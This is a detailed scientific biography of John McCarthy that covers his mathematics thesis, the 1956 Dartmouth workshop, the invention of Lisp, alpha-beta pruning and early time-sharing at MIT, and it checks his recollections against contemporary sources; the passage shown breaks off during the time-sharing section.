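# John McCarthy: a scientific biography, from Princeton mathematics to the Stanford AI Laboratory

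## From mathematics to artificial intelligence, 1944–1957

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician who gave artificial intelligence its name, created the programming language Lisp and was an early advocate of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once as if each were alone with it. He started an AI group at MIT with Marvin Minsky and another at Stanford, and he worked for half a century on giving machines common sense through logic. Much of the story of his early career comes from his later recollections, which are frank but sometimes wrong about dates and sums, so it is worth checking them against papers from the time.

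### Caltech and the Hixon Symposium

McCarthy's parents were immigrants, an Irish labour organiser and a Lithuanian Jewish journalist, and both were active Communists in the 1930s. Because of their politics, they had translations of Russian children's books in the house. McCarthy told Nilsson (2007), in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, that one of these, the popular science book *100,000 Whys*, had influenced him before he reached high school. He then taught himself calculus from the textbooks used at nearby Caltech, and skipped two years of mathematics courses when he entered Caltech in 1944, according to Nilsson's (2012) memoir, *John McCarthy*. Caltech suspended him for missing physical education classes. He spent part of 1945 and 1946 as an army private, then returned to Caltech and received his bachelor's degree in 1948.

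That September, at the start of a year of graduate work, McCarthy attended the Hixon Symposium on Cerebral Mechanisms in Behavior at Caltech. The participants included the psychologists Karl Lashley and Wolfgang Köhler, and speakers compared the brain with the computer. McCarthy always dated his interest in intelligent machines from this meeting, and for years he assumed that someone there had proposed making computers behave intelligently. When he looked up the proceedings four decades later, for a lecture in Japan, he found no hint of such a proposal. He seems to have come up with the idea of building an intelligent machine himself, after hearing the speakers' comparison.

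McCarthy could not test his 1948 program because Caltech had no computer that year. The few programming lectures he attended concerned a machine nobody had yet built. When he learned to program, in 1955, he realised that his 1948 program would not have worked.

### A thesis on successive projection

McCarthy moved to Princeton in September 1949 because it was the best place for mathematics. Solomon Lefschetz, the department chairman, asked him what his thesis would be about. McCarthy did not know, but he got a notebook and had a topic by the end of the year.

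The topic was a way of solving differential equations by going back and forth between two easier problems. Suppose an unknown function f of x and y must satisfy a·∂f/∂x + b·∂f/∂y = 0, where a and b are known functions. McCarthy looked for the gradient of f, the pair (u, v) of its rates of change in the x and y directions, rather than for f itself. The pair must be the gradient of some function, and it must satisfy au + bv = 0 at every point. The pairs that meet the first condition form one space, those that meet the second form another, and the gradients of solutions lie where the two spaces intersect.

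Each condition is manageable alone, so one starts with any pair (u, v), replaces it with the nearest gradient, replaces that with the nearest pair satisfying the algebraic condition, and repeats. John von Neumann had already proved that, for two spaces of a suitable kind, this process converges to a point in both. In *Projection Operators and Partial Differential Equations*, McCarthy (1951) extended the theorem to any finite number of spaces and worked out the projections for particular kinds of equation.

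His own illustration was two lines crossing in a plane. The process starts at a point on the first line, drops a perpendicular to the second, and from there drops one back to the first. Each drop multiplies the distance to the crossing point by the cosine of the angle between the lines, so a round trip multiplies it by the cosine squared. With lines at 60 degrees the factor is 0.25, and five round trips bring the distance below a thousandth of its starting value. At 5 degrees the process still converges, but the factor is about 0.992 and the same improvement takes roughly 900 round trips, which makes it nearly useless.

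In 1951 McCarthy could prove that his method converged, but not how fast. He more or less settled the question 37 years later in *Successive Projection May not be a Good Method* (McCarthy 1988). He took the very simple equation ∂f/∂y = 0 on a square and split the starting guess into waves, each with m cycles in the x direction and n in the y direction. A round trip multiplies such a wave by m²/(m² + n²), which is again the squared cosine. For m = 10 and n = 1 this factor is 0.990, so the wave hardly shrinks. McCarthy expected this behaviour to be typical, and remarked that he should have found the example in 1951 but had been too taken up with the general problem.

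Biographers disagree about who supervised McCarthy's doctoral thesis. Nilsson's memoir names Lefschetz, while some reference works name Donald C. Spencer. In the acknowledgements, McCarthy thanked Spencer for "aid and encouragement in the preparation of this thesis", and thanked Lefschetz and Max Schiffer for getting him started on differential equations. The acknowledgements are not a formal record of supervision, but they are the best contemporary evidence. They suggest that Spencer was the supervisor and that Lefschetz's earlier role led to the confusion.

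### Two automata and a disappointing book

While working on his thesis, McCarthy also pursued his other interest through a model he had begun to think about at Caltech. The model consisted of two finite automata, which are abstract machines that have a fixed number of internal states and move between them according to the input they receive. One automaton represented a brain and the other its environment, and each received the other's output as its input. McCarthy described the idea to von Neumann in their only interview, and von Neumann told him to write it up.

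He never did, because he decided it was a bad idea. Such an automaton is in effect a table listing the next state for every state and input. The table might well produce intelligent behaviour, but it would not state what the machine knows. If the machine "knows" that a door is locked, that knowledge is spread over many transitions, and nobody could read it off the table or add a new fact by writing it down. McCarthy thought that brains somehow represent what they know explicitly and reason about it, and he wanted computers to do the same. This objection shaped nearly everything he later did in AI, beginning with the Advice Taker, his 1958 proposal for a program that reasons from sentences. The approach he rejected still interested Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1955 was planning to study simple brain models matched to simple environments.

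McCarthy stayed at Princeton as an instructor until 1953. He already knew Minsky, a fellow graduate student in mathematics there, and in the summer of 1952 both worked in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories. Shannon and McCarthy agreed to collect a volume of papers, which appeared in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. Shannon had wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. McCarthy had hoped for papers on machine intelligence, but only one or two contributors wrote about it. Most wrote about automata as mathematics, and he found many of the submissions pedestrian. He conceded to Nilsson that he had no right to complain, since the book contained a famous paper by the logician Stephen Kleene.

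### Dartmouth and the IBM 704

From 1953 McCarthy was an acting assistant professor at Stanford, where he published on differential equations and wrote nothing on machine intelligence. Stanford had three acting assistant professors and decided to keep two, but not McCarthy, who said, "I was the third". In February 1955 he became an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire.

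The move brought him to computers through a gift from IBM, which had agreed to place one of its 704 machines at MIT. McCarthy told William Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with John McCarthy*, that MIT would have the machine for one shift, other New England colleges for a second, and IBM for the third. Nathaniel Rochester, who ran information research at IBM's Poughkeepsie laboratory, toured the colleges, met McCarthy, who represented Dartmouth, and hired him for the summer of 1955.

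The 704 was a large vacuum-tube computer for scientific work. It had magnetic-core memory and circuits for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Each 36-bit word of memory had room for two memory addresses, which later mattered for Lisp. Programmers at first wrote for it in machine instructions or in a symbolic shorthand for them. FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, let them write something close to ordinary algebra. A FORTRAN program is largely a series of assignment statements such as X = A + B*C, which computes the right-hand side and stores the result under the name X. A program called a compiler translates these statements into machine instructions.

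Under batch processing, the normal practice, few users ever sat at the computer. A programmer punched a program onto cards and handed the deck to operators, who ran the waiting jobs one after another and returned the printed results hours later. A misplaced comma could delay the work by a day. The system kept a very expensive machine busy, and an engineer with a long calculation could tolerate the wait. But it suited McCarthy badly, because he wanted to watch a program run, change it and watch it again.

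### The proposal of August 1955

McCarthy was already planning a summer meeting before the summer at IBM that he remembered as his conversion to full-time work on AI. Grace Solomonoff, drawing partly on the Rockefeller Foundation's file on the project, dates his first approach to the foundation to February 1955 and a meeting there, with Shannon, to June (*Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*). McCarthy also told Aspray that he had "turned Rochester on to AI". That cannot be the whole truth, because Rochester wrote that summer that he had been working on originality in machines, on and off, for about five years.

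In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon asked for a two-month study by ten people. The study was based on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The topics included neuron nets, language, the theory of how long a calculation must take, self-improving machines, and the role of randomness in creative thought. The four believed that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the computers' lack of speed or memory.

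Each man added a research plan, and McCarthy's shows how he was thinking after the automaton model failed. He thought that trial and error applied directly to sensations and movements would never yield complicated behaviour, and that people apply it at a higher level, by forming conjectures in language and testing them. Existing formal languages were of little help because they had been designed either for instructing computers or for arguing about mathematical proofs. McCarthy wanted an artificial language in which short English arguments would stay short and users could refer to their own progress on a problem, with rules for making guesses as well as rules of proof.

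McCarthy came up with the phrase "artificial intelligence", and in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) he says he chose it after his experience with *Automata Studies* because this time he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". According to Grace Solomonoff, he also wanted to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and with its forceful founder, Norbert Wiener. McCarthy had a vague feeling that he had come across the phrase before, but no one ever traced an earlier use.

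McCarthy and his colleagues estimated the cost at $13,500, more than half of it for six salaries of $1,200, though he later recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000. The foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, explained in a letter of 30 November 1955 that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and justified only "a modest gamble". The Rockefeller Archive Center has published part of the letter.

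### The summer of 1956

By the time the money was certain, most of the people McCarthy wanted had made summer plans. He thought afterwards that he should have aimed for 1957. In May he sent Morison a list of eleven participants, six of whom were to attend for the full period, but two of those six never came.

The best evidence about the workshop is the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More, on which Grace Solomonoff bases her history. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August, on the top floor of the Dartmouth mathematics department. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who were there at some point, among them the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, the mathematician John Nash and Arthur Samuel of IBM, who was writing a program that learned checkers. On a typical day, three to eight people attended. Only Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy are said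 to have stayed throughout, and Minsky may not have, since he is not among the four people in More's attendance record for the week of 16 July.

Usually one participant led a discussion of his own work. Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired itself at random until it became stable. The listeners readily saw its weaknesses. It kept no memory of earlier solutions, and the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of its units. According to Solomonoff's notes, McCarthy commented that the only real problem was search and how to speed it up. On 7 August he asked the others about working together on chess, perhaps using the 704, and their enthusiasm was mixed.

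Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for only a few days, were well ahead of everyone else. They and Clifford Shaw had a working program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in formal logic. McCarthy learned list processing from them and later based Lisp on it. Minsky suggested a geometry program that would try to prove a statement only if it was true in a diagram, and Rochester took the idea back to IBM.

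McCarthy himself judged the results harshly. He had heard of successful summer studies on defence topics and supposed that enough clever people could make substantial progress in a few months. He told Nilsson that this turned out to be "very much over optimistic". The participants did no real joint work and produced no report. Those already working on AI carried on as before, and those who mainly worked on other things did not take it up.

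### How far the workshop founded the field

Despite all this, the workshop is still regarded as the birthplace of AI. In its announcement of an anniversary conference in October 2026, *What Must Remain Human?*, Dartmouth says that the 1956 project launched the field.

The claim that research on artificial intelligence began at Dartmouth is hard to defend. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed using computers to produce intelligence. The Macy meetings on cybernetics and a 1951 conference in Paris had brought people together to discuss minds and machines. Newell and Simon had been at work since 1954, and McCarthy himself called Newell the first computer-based AI professional. Dartmouth did introduce researchers to one another and give the field a name. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Leora Morgenstern, whom Nilsson quotes, thought its achievement was that McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and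 Simon committed themselves to defining a discipline. This seems about right, although Newell and Simon went on calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years.

Stanford University's online biography, *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, calls it ironic that McCarthy, who had little use for puffery, is best known for a feat of marketing, choosing the brand name "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2025) goes further and treats AI as an overhyped brand that people have attached since 1955 to a changing set of loosely related technologies. The podcast network TWiT, summarising Haigh's research, adds that the term was first used to attract research funding.

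The phrase "artificial intelligence" did first appear in a grant application, but it did little to raise money. The foundation found the subject obscure and granted little more than half of what McCarthy had requested. His stated motive, to stop contributors from drifting back to automata theory, fits the sequence of events better. He also introduced the term with a definite conjecture and his own research programme on language and reasoning, which he followed for the rest of his life. The term has since been applied to many unrelated techniques, which is a fair criticism of how the field later used it but a weaker criticism of McCarthy for choosing it.

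McCarthy soon left Dartmouth. John Kemeny, the head of mathematics who had hired him, arranged a Sloan fellowship for him, and in 1957 McCarthy took it to MIT, where he could use the IBM 704 and Minsky was nearby at Harvard. Kemeny expected him back. "I double-crossed him", McCarthy said, "by not returning to Dartmouth".

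## Lisp and the MIT Artificial Intelligence Project

In autumn 1958 McCarthy became an assistant professor of communication sciences at MIT, where Minsky now taught mathematics. The two had just decided they wanted an AI project when Jerome Wiesner, the head of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, came down the hall and asked what they needed. McCarthy told Nilsson that he asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch for punching programs onto cards. Wiesner answered, "And how about six graduate students?" He had promised to support six mathematics students on a large armed-services contract and did not know what to do with them.

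Nobody wrote a proposal for the project. McCarthy (1979) explained in *History of Lisp* that the contract left Wiesner free to start whatever he found scientifically interesting. The first programmers were Steve Russell and Klim Maling, and their main job was to implement Lisp, short for "list processor".

### Why FORTRAN was not enough

McCarthy had wanted a language for AI work on the IBM 704 since the Dartmouth workshop, where Newell and Simon described the Information Processing Language (IPL). They and Shaw had used it to write the Logic Theorist. An AI program handles formulas and sentences of unpredictable size, so it is awkward to reserve a fixed block of memory for each. IPL stored this data as lists. Each cell of a list held an item and the address of the next cell, so a list could grow by adding any free cell. IPL also allowed recursion, in which a routine calls itself.

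McCarthy adopted IPL's lists but disliked the language. IPL programs were sequences of low-level commands, in a format that came from a loading program for the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC computer. FORTRAN let programmers nest functions, as in algebra, and McCarthy saw that nested functions could pick out any part of a list in a single line. Paul Abrahams, one of the MIT students, later remembered Lisp's original design as coming from IPL. Stoyan (1980), in *The History of LISP*, calls this wrong or at least misleading. He is right about the form of the language, but Lisp plainly took its list structure from IPL, as McCarthy always acknowledged.

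The first attempt to combine lists with algebra took place at IBM. Rochester had put Herbert Gelernter, a new PhD, to work on Minsky's idea for a geometry program, with McCarthy as a consultant. McCarthy advised adding list processing to FORTRAN, since a new compiler would take years. Gelernter and his colleague Carl Gerberich did so and called the result the FORTRAN List Processing Language, or FLPL. They also improved on McCarthy's plan by using a function to build a new cell, where he had used a command. The function's value was the new cell's location, so a programmer could build a complicated list by nesting one call inside another.

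McCarthy found another weakness in FORTRAN in 1957 and 1958, while writing routines for legal chess moves. FORTRAN's IF statement sent the program to one of three places, depending on whether a number was negative, zero or positive. He found this so awkward that he wrote a function, XIF(M, N1, N2), which returned N1 if M was zero and N2 if it was not. But FORTRAN computed all three arguments before entering the function, including the one it would discard. McCarthy therefore invented the conditional expression, written (p₁ → e₁, …, pₙ → eₙ). The computer tests the conditions p from left to right, stops at the first true one, and computes only the corresponding e.

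This saves time, but its real importance is that it makes recursive definitions work. The factorial of a number, for instance, becomes

n! = (n = 0 → 1, T → n·(n − 1)!)

where T means "true" and so serves as "otherwise". To find 2!, the computer needs 2·1!, then 2·1·0!, and there it stops, because 0! is 1. With XIF it would also have to work out (−1)!, which calls for (−2)!, and so on for ever. McCarthy campaigned for conditional expressions in Algol, the international language then under design. He failed in 1958 but succeeded in 1960, when the committee adopted John Backus's wording, "if … then … else". Some version of it is now in almost every programming language.

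Back at IBM in the summer of 1958, McCarthy chose differentiating algebraic expressions as a test problem. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so a program that differentiates a sum has to apply itself to each term. FORTRAN did not allow this recursion, and FLPL inherited the restriction. As McCarthy remembered it, the IBM group thought recursion and conditional expressions unnecessary. He could not run his differentiation program, and he went to MIT that autumn knowing he needed a new language.

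In 1979 McCarthy also listed the λ-notation of the logician Alonzo Church among that summer's innovations. The notation turns a formula into a function by naming its variables, so λ((x, y), y² + x) is the function that gives 19 when x is 3 and y is 4. McCarthy borrowed only the notation, and admitted that he had not understood the rest of Church's book. His dating seems slightly early, because Stoyan found no λ in McCarthy's first memo on the language, which Stoyan dates to early September 1958. McCarthy added λ soon afterwards, when he tried to write machine code for a function that takes another function as an argument.

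The same memo, *An Algebraic Language for the Manipulation of Symbolic Expressions*, describes a Lisp far less elegant than the textbook version. McCarthy called the design "incomplete". It had assignments and jumps like FORTRAN's, treated lists as numerical addresses, and required the programmer to erase unwanted lists by hand. Lisp became mathematically neat as the work went on, and McCarthy made neatness one of his aims only after that.

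### Lists in the memory of the 704

The 704 identified each word of its memory by a 15-bit address. A 36-bit word had four parts: a 3-bit prefix, a 15-bit "decrement", a 3-bit tag and a 15-bit "address". Special instructions could extract either 15-bit part, so one word could conveniently hold two pointers to other words.

Lisp's basic functions come from this layout. The function car, for "contents of the address part of register", follows the pointer to a list's first item. The function cdr, for "contents of the decrement part of register", follows the pointer to the rest of the list. The list (A B) takes up two words. The first points to A and to the second, which points to B and to NIL, the symbol that ends a list. So car[(A B)] is A, and cdr[(A B)] is (B). The function cons, for "construct", does the reverse by putting two pointers in a free word and returning that word's location, so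 cons[A; (B)] is (A B).

Algebra fits the same scheme if the operator comes first. The expression x + 3x becomes (PLUS X (TIMES 3 X)), and a program can tell that it is a sum just by taking its car. McCarthy's function diff needs only three rules:

- The derivative of a single symbol or number is 1 if it is the variable and 0 otherwise.
- The derivative of a sum is PLUS followed by the derivatives of the terms.
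- The derivative of a product is a sum of products, in each of which a different factor gives way to its derivative.

Take (PLUS X (TIMES 3 X)). Its car is PLUS, so diff keeps PLUS and applies itself to each term in the cdr. The term X is the variable and gives 1. The term (TIMES 3 X) is a product of two factors. Replacing 3 by its derivative gives (TIMES 0 X), and replacing X by its derivative gives (TIMES 3 1). The complete result is

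(PLUS 1 (PLUS (TIMES 0 X) (TIMES 3 1)))

which is 1 + (0·x + 3·1), or 4. The function diff does not do this last step. Simplification needs a program of its own, and S. H. Goldberg, a student, wrote an early one for calculations on electrical networks. James Slagle later went in the harder direction, from derivatives back to integrals. His Lisp program integrated about 70 expressions, 38 of them from MIT's freshman calculus examinations, according to the laboratory's progress report no. 60.

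### How eval became an interpreter

The group meant to write a compiler, but IBM's FORTRAN compiler had taken about 30 person-years, so Russell, Maling and the students first translated Lisp functions into 704 instructions by hand to gain experience. Testing these translations was slow. Abrahams remembered that a standard run took a little over five minutes, so the programmers would book a five-minute slot, knowing it was too short, and then persuade the operator to give them another minute.

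McCarthy was writing a paper to show that Lisp was a good way to describe computation in general. Theorists used Turing machines, imaginary devices that read and write symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other when given a description of it, but the universal machine's own description is long and hard to follow. McCarthy wanted to show that a universal function in Lisp was shorter and clearer.

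A universal Lisp function has to take other Lisp functions as data, so McCarthy needed a way to write programs as lists. In this notation, car[x] becomes (CAR X), a λ-expression becomes a list that starts with LAMBDA, and a conditional expression becomes a list that starts with COND. QUOTE marks something to take literally, so (QUOTE A) means the symbol A rather than the value of a variable called A. The universal function, eval[e; a], computes the value of any expression e written this way, using the list a, which records the current value of each variable.

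Suppose that e is ((LAMBDA (X) (CONS X (QUOTE (B)))) (QUOTE A)) and that a is empty. This applies a function of X to the symbol A, and eval deals with it as follows:

1. The expression starts with a LAMBDA list, so eval first evaluates the argument, (QUOTE A), and gets A.
2. It puts the pair (X A) at the front of a, to record that X now stands for A.
3. It turns to the body of the function, (CONS X (QUOTE (B))), and finds that both parts after CONS need evaluating.
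4. It looks up X in a and finds A. From (QUOTE (B)) it gets (B).
5. It applies cons to A and (B), which gives (A B).

*Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (McCarthy, 1960) gives the full definition of eval and its helper functions in about a page. Recursion theorists ignored the definition because it did not address the questions that interested them.

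Russell noticed that if he translated eval into machine code he would have an interpreter, a program that runs other Lisp programs without compiling them. McCarthy told him that he was confusing theory with practice, since this eval was for reading and not for computing. Russell did it anyway. He and Maling also had to correct it, because the published eval contained mistakes. When it looked up a function by name, for example, it evaluated the arguments once too often. McCarthy wrote in a 1995 note that the printed version "isn't quite right".

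The interpreter fixed Lisp's appearance before anyone had meant to. McCarthy had intended programmers to use a more conventional notation, with square brackets and FORTRAN-like statements, and thought of the list form as a device for the paper. But the interpreter ran the list form, users got used to it, and nobody finished defining the other notation. McCarthy came to regret some choices he had made lightly, such as the extra parentheses in COND and the use of the number zero for both "false" and the empty list. The lack of commas in Lisp's lists may also be an accident. The 1960 paper has (A, B), but according to a story that Stoyan repeats, the printing program left the commas out and everyone found the lists easier to read.

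McCarthy later thought that Lisp might have survived because its programs are lists, a feature that everyone, including him, had regarded as a disadvantage. Representing programs as lists makes it easy for one Lisp program to write or change another.

### When Lisp first ran

McCarthy designed the core of Lisp in 1958, but the date of the first working system is less clear. David Park, who joined the group that November, remembered that eval was already running. Stoyan suspects that Park had seen only the collection of hand-translated functions. The evidence from the following spring is firmer. In March, McCarthy (1959) and his group drafted manual pages explaining how to write programs for eval and its companion function, apply. In April they reported that apply was working and that they were using it to test programs. Stoyan concludes in *Early LISP History (1956-1959)* that the system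 was a serious program by May 1959.

McCarthy told Nilsson that he had written eval for a progress report due out in January 1959. That date is probably a few months too early, since McCarthy and Minsky, in a later report, date the one containing "Recursive functions" to 15 April 1959. Phyllis Fox's manual for the first version, LISP 1, is dated 1 March 1960, and McCarthy's paper appeared in a journal that April.

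### Garbage collection

A program like diff builds many lists and soon stops using most of them. In IPL the programmer had to erase each one explicitly, and erasing a list that another part of the program still needed could ruin the computation. McCarthy did not want to clutter his short definition of diff with erase instructions.

One solution was to keep a count in each cell of how many pointers led to it, and to reuse the cell when the count fell to zero. The 704's word had no good place for the count. The two pointers left only six bits, three in the prefix and three in the tag, separated by the decrement. Even combined, these bits could count only to 63. George Collins made the method work in 1960 on a computer with 48-bit words.

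McCarthy chose not to reclaim any memory until it ran out. The system began with about 15,000 free words. When none were left for cons to use, the system started from a fixed set of locations that held the lists in use, followed every chain of car and cdr pointers, and made the sign of each word it reached negative. It stopped following a chain when it came to a word that was already negative. It then went through all of list memory, returned every word that was still positive to the free list, and made the negative signs positive again. The words that no chain reached were safe to reuse because they could no longer affect the program.

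Reclaiming memory took several seconds and was only worthwhile if it recovered several thousand words. Nilsson's memoir and Stoyan both date the method to 1959, and Stoyan thinks the idea was probably McCarthy's own. Daniel Edwards wrote the program. The group already called it "garbage collection", but the 1960 paper uses the more polite term "reclamation".

### Faults and credits

The first version of Lisp stored each number as a list, which made arithmetic very slow. Even after improvements, the early Lisps did numerical work 10 to 100 times more slowly than FORTRAN.

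Slagle found a subtler fault when he wrote a function to search an expression x for a part with some property. It was meant to search the cdr of x first and, if that failed, the car. He wrote the second step as a small function, which he passed along for later use. By the time Lisp called this small function, x stood for a smaller piece of the expression. Because eval looked up the most recent value of x, the function searched the wrong part. McCarthy took this for an ordinary bug and was confident that Russell would soon fix it. The repair, called FUNARG, stored a function together with the values its variables had when the program created the function.

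In 1974 McCarthy credited FUNARG to Russell and Edwards. In 1979 he named only Russell, but added that Park believed Patrick Fischer had contributed. Stoyan thinks the repair was half-hearted. Many later systems dropped FUNARG, and their interpreters and compilers could treat the same variable differently. Most Lisp programmers appreciated the proper solution only after Scheme, a 1975 dialect, made it standard.

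McCarthy's account is least fair to Robert Brayton, whose compiler he called unsuccessful. Stoyan reports that Brayton, with help from Maling and Park, got it working with few errors. McCarthy's own 1960 paper supports Stoyan's account, since McCarthy wrote there that compiled functions ran about 60 times as fast as interpreted ones. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin used Lisp itself to write the better-known compiler for LISP 1.5, the improved version of 1962. McCarthy repeated a claim that theirs was the first compiler written in the language it compiled.

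A smaller discrepancy concerns LABEL, a notation that lets a function refer to itself. McCarthy attributed it to Rochester in 1979, but in 1960 he had thanked Rochester for noticing the problem LABEL solves and for finding an alternative to it. He warned readers that he had made mistakes about credit before and was only tentatively claiming whatever he did not assign to others. Stoyan's account is only partly independent, because he relied on McCarthy's recollections as well as the memos. Still, nothing Stoyan found undermines McCarthy's claim to the conditional expression, eval or the overall design.

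As of 2026, most AI programmers use Python, but Lisp is still in use as a family of dialects, including Common Lisp, Scheme, Racket and Clojure. The Emacs text editor and the AutoCAD drawing program each have a Lisp dialect for writing extensions, and engineers check hardware designs with ACL2, a theorem prover based on Common Lisp. Garbage collection has spread more widely than Lisp itself, to languages including Java, Python and JavaScript.

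### Alpha-beta and the chess program

The chess routines that had led McCarthy to conditional expressions also grew into a complete program. In 1959 five MIT freshmen, Alan Kotok, Elwyn Berlekamp, Michael Lieberman, Charles Niessen and Robert Wagner, began building on his work. They wrote their program in FORTRAN rather than Lisp. By 1962 it could beat amateurs, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alan Kotok* (2004). Kotok described it in his bachelor's thesis, *A Chess Playing Program for the IBM 7090 Computer* (1962).

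A simple chess program tries every move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, then scores the final positions. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that it will choose the highest on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest. This method, called minimax, quickly becomes too slow as the depth increases, because the number of positions multiplies with every turn.

McCarthy proposed a method, now known as alpha-beta pruning, that skips much of the work of a minimax search. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least +1. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines captures the program's queen, for a score of −9. Since the opponent can hold the program to −9 or less after the second move, the program will not play it. The program can ignore the other replies to that move and still make the same choice as full minimax.

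The saving depends on looking at the best moves first. In *The α-β Heuristic*, a revision of a 1961 memo, Edwards and Hart (1963) give a formula that they credit to Levin. With b choices at every turn and an even number n of turns, the program has to examine, at best, 2b^(n/2) − 1 final positions instead of bⁿ. For three choices and four turns, that is 17 positions instead of 81. In chess, with around 35 choices per turn, perfect ordering would cut the final positions after four turns from about 1.5 million to 2,449. A program could thus look almost twice as far ahead for the same effort.

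It is not certain who first thought of alpha-beta pruning. McCarthy recalled criticising Alex Bernstein's chess program at Dartmouth in 1956 for lacking it, but nobody wrote down an exact procedure then. Samuel's checkers program and the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon both contained some form of the idea, and Soviet researchers reached it independently. McCarthy told Nilsson that Donald Knuth had investigated but could not establish who had used the full method and who had used a weaker version. McCarthy's own early version was more complicated, with an optimistic and a pessimistic score for each position. By his account, he supplied the name "alpha-beta" but did not realise that the simple form always agrees with minimax until Edwards and Hart showed it. He has a good claim to be one of the idea's independent inventors.

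After moving to Stanford in 1962, McCarthy improved Kotok's program, and in 1965 he challenged a group at Moscow's Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics to a match between their programs. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the four games, played by telegraph, began on 22 November 1966 and lasted a year. The Computer History Museum's caption to *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090* (1967) gives nine months. The Moscow program, by Georgy Adelson-Velsky and his colleagues, looked three turns ahead in the first two games and five in the last two. It won the match 3–1, with two wins and two draws. Nilsson judged that neither program played very well.

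## Time-sharing and the founding of the Stanford laboratory

While his students worked on Lisp and chess, McCarthy was trying to change the way everyone at MIT used the computer. He had thought of time-sharing around 1955, when he first encountered computers, and was surprised that IBM and other manufacturers were not already aiming for it. At MIT he wanted it for his own research. In *Notes on the History of Time-Sharing at M.I.T*, McCarthy (1972) recalled thinking that AI needed constant interaction with the machine, especially if he was ever to run the Advice Taker.

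McCarthy began with a single typewriter, which he and Minsky planned in autumn 1957 to attach to the IBM 704. Pressing a key would make the computer interrupt its program at the next jump instruction, store the character and resume the program. IBM gave permission, but nobody at MIT's Computation Center treated the job as urgent. Then McCarthy heard of a better device, which IBM had built so that Boeing could connect a wind tunnel to a 704. It could interrupt a program after any instruction, but it rented for $2,500 a month, and MIT had to beg IBM for one. The device took a year or two to arrive.

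### The memo to Morse

By then McCarthy wanted a full system with many users. He proposed one in a memo dated 1 January 1959, *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (McCarthy, 1959), to Philip Morse, the physicist who directed the Computation Center. MIT expected a transistorised version of the IBM 709, the successor to the 704, in about July 1960. McCarthy wanted to change completely how people used the new machine, and predicted that all computers would one day work this way.

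Users of the Center waited between 3 and 36 hours for results. McCarthy wanted to cut this to about one second for some purposes, and thought people would then get their programs working five times as fast. The wait mattered so much because most users spent nearly all their time finding mistakes in their programs, and then needed only one successful run to solve their problem.

By a rough calculation, debugging needed little computing. A typical test run lasted three minutes, long enough for the 704 to execute 7 million instructions. In that time it could execute each instruction in a 500-instruction program 14,000 times. A programmer stepping through the same program to look for errors would execute each instruction about 10 times at most, for a total of 5,000 instructions, or 1/1,400 of the run.

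The computer spent most of its time converting programs and numbers from one form to another and reading and writing cards and tape. The long wait also created work, because a programmer could not know in advance which memory registers would reveal a mistake. He had the computer print perhaps 1,000 of them, of which he read about 20. Asking for those 20 one at a time would have taken 20 runs, or at least 60 hours at three hours a run. At a keyboard he could look at one register, decide which to look at next, correct the program and try again. This would be affordable only if the computer served other people while he was thinking.

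For time-sharing, McCarthy needed terminals, such as the Flexowriter, an electric typewriter that a computer could read from and print on, and an "exchange" to connect them to the machine. He also needed interrupts, which make a computer leave one program to do something else. Engineers already understood this equipment, because computers that controlled other machinery ran several programs at once. But the programs in those systems were already free of errors and designed to run together, while MIT would have a "continuously changing population of programs, most of which are erroneous".

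The operating system therefore had three hard jobs. It had to find room in memory for each program, so programs had to work wherever the system put them. It had to regain control when a program halted or entered an endless loop. McCarthy proposed doing this by turning the halt instruction into an interrupt and adding an alarm clock. The system also had to stop one person's faulty program from overwriting another's. The best safeguard was a circuit that caught any reference outside a program's own memory, but McCarthy was not sure that IBM could add one. Without it, he would rely on compilers that produced only well-behaved programs. He thought people worried too much about this danger.

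In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*, McCarthy (1983) admitted that he had underestimated the computing capacity that time-sharing needs. He still did not know where all the computer time went, "and neither does anyone else". His estimate was probably too low partly because it covered only the program under test. It left out moving programs in and out of memory, and the compiling and editing that people do once they have a terminal. He had also failed to say how many terminals he wanted or where they would go, and he suspected that he had been trying to make the project look easier than it was.

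Someone later suggested that McCarthy had misdated the memo and had written it in January 1960. He doubted this, since by the end of 1959 he would have called the new machine by its name, the 7090. The memo's timetable also supports the earlier date, because he asked for a long period of preparation before July 1960, which would make little sense with only six months left.

### Time-stealing and CTSS

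The first result was a demonstration of Lisp that the group called "time-stealing". Arnold Siegel connected one Flexowriter to the 704, and Russell organised a rehearsal. McCarthy typed in the computer room while visitors from industry watched him on rented closed-circuit television in a fourth-floor lecture room. A small program at the bottom of memory collected what he typed while an ordinary batch job ran. The computer processed the typing only after that job ended, then went back to the queue. This worked because at certain hours the Center limited every job to one minute.

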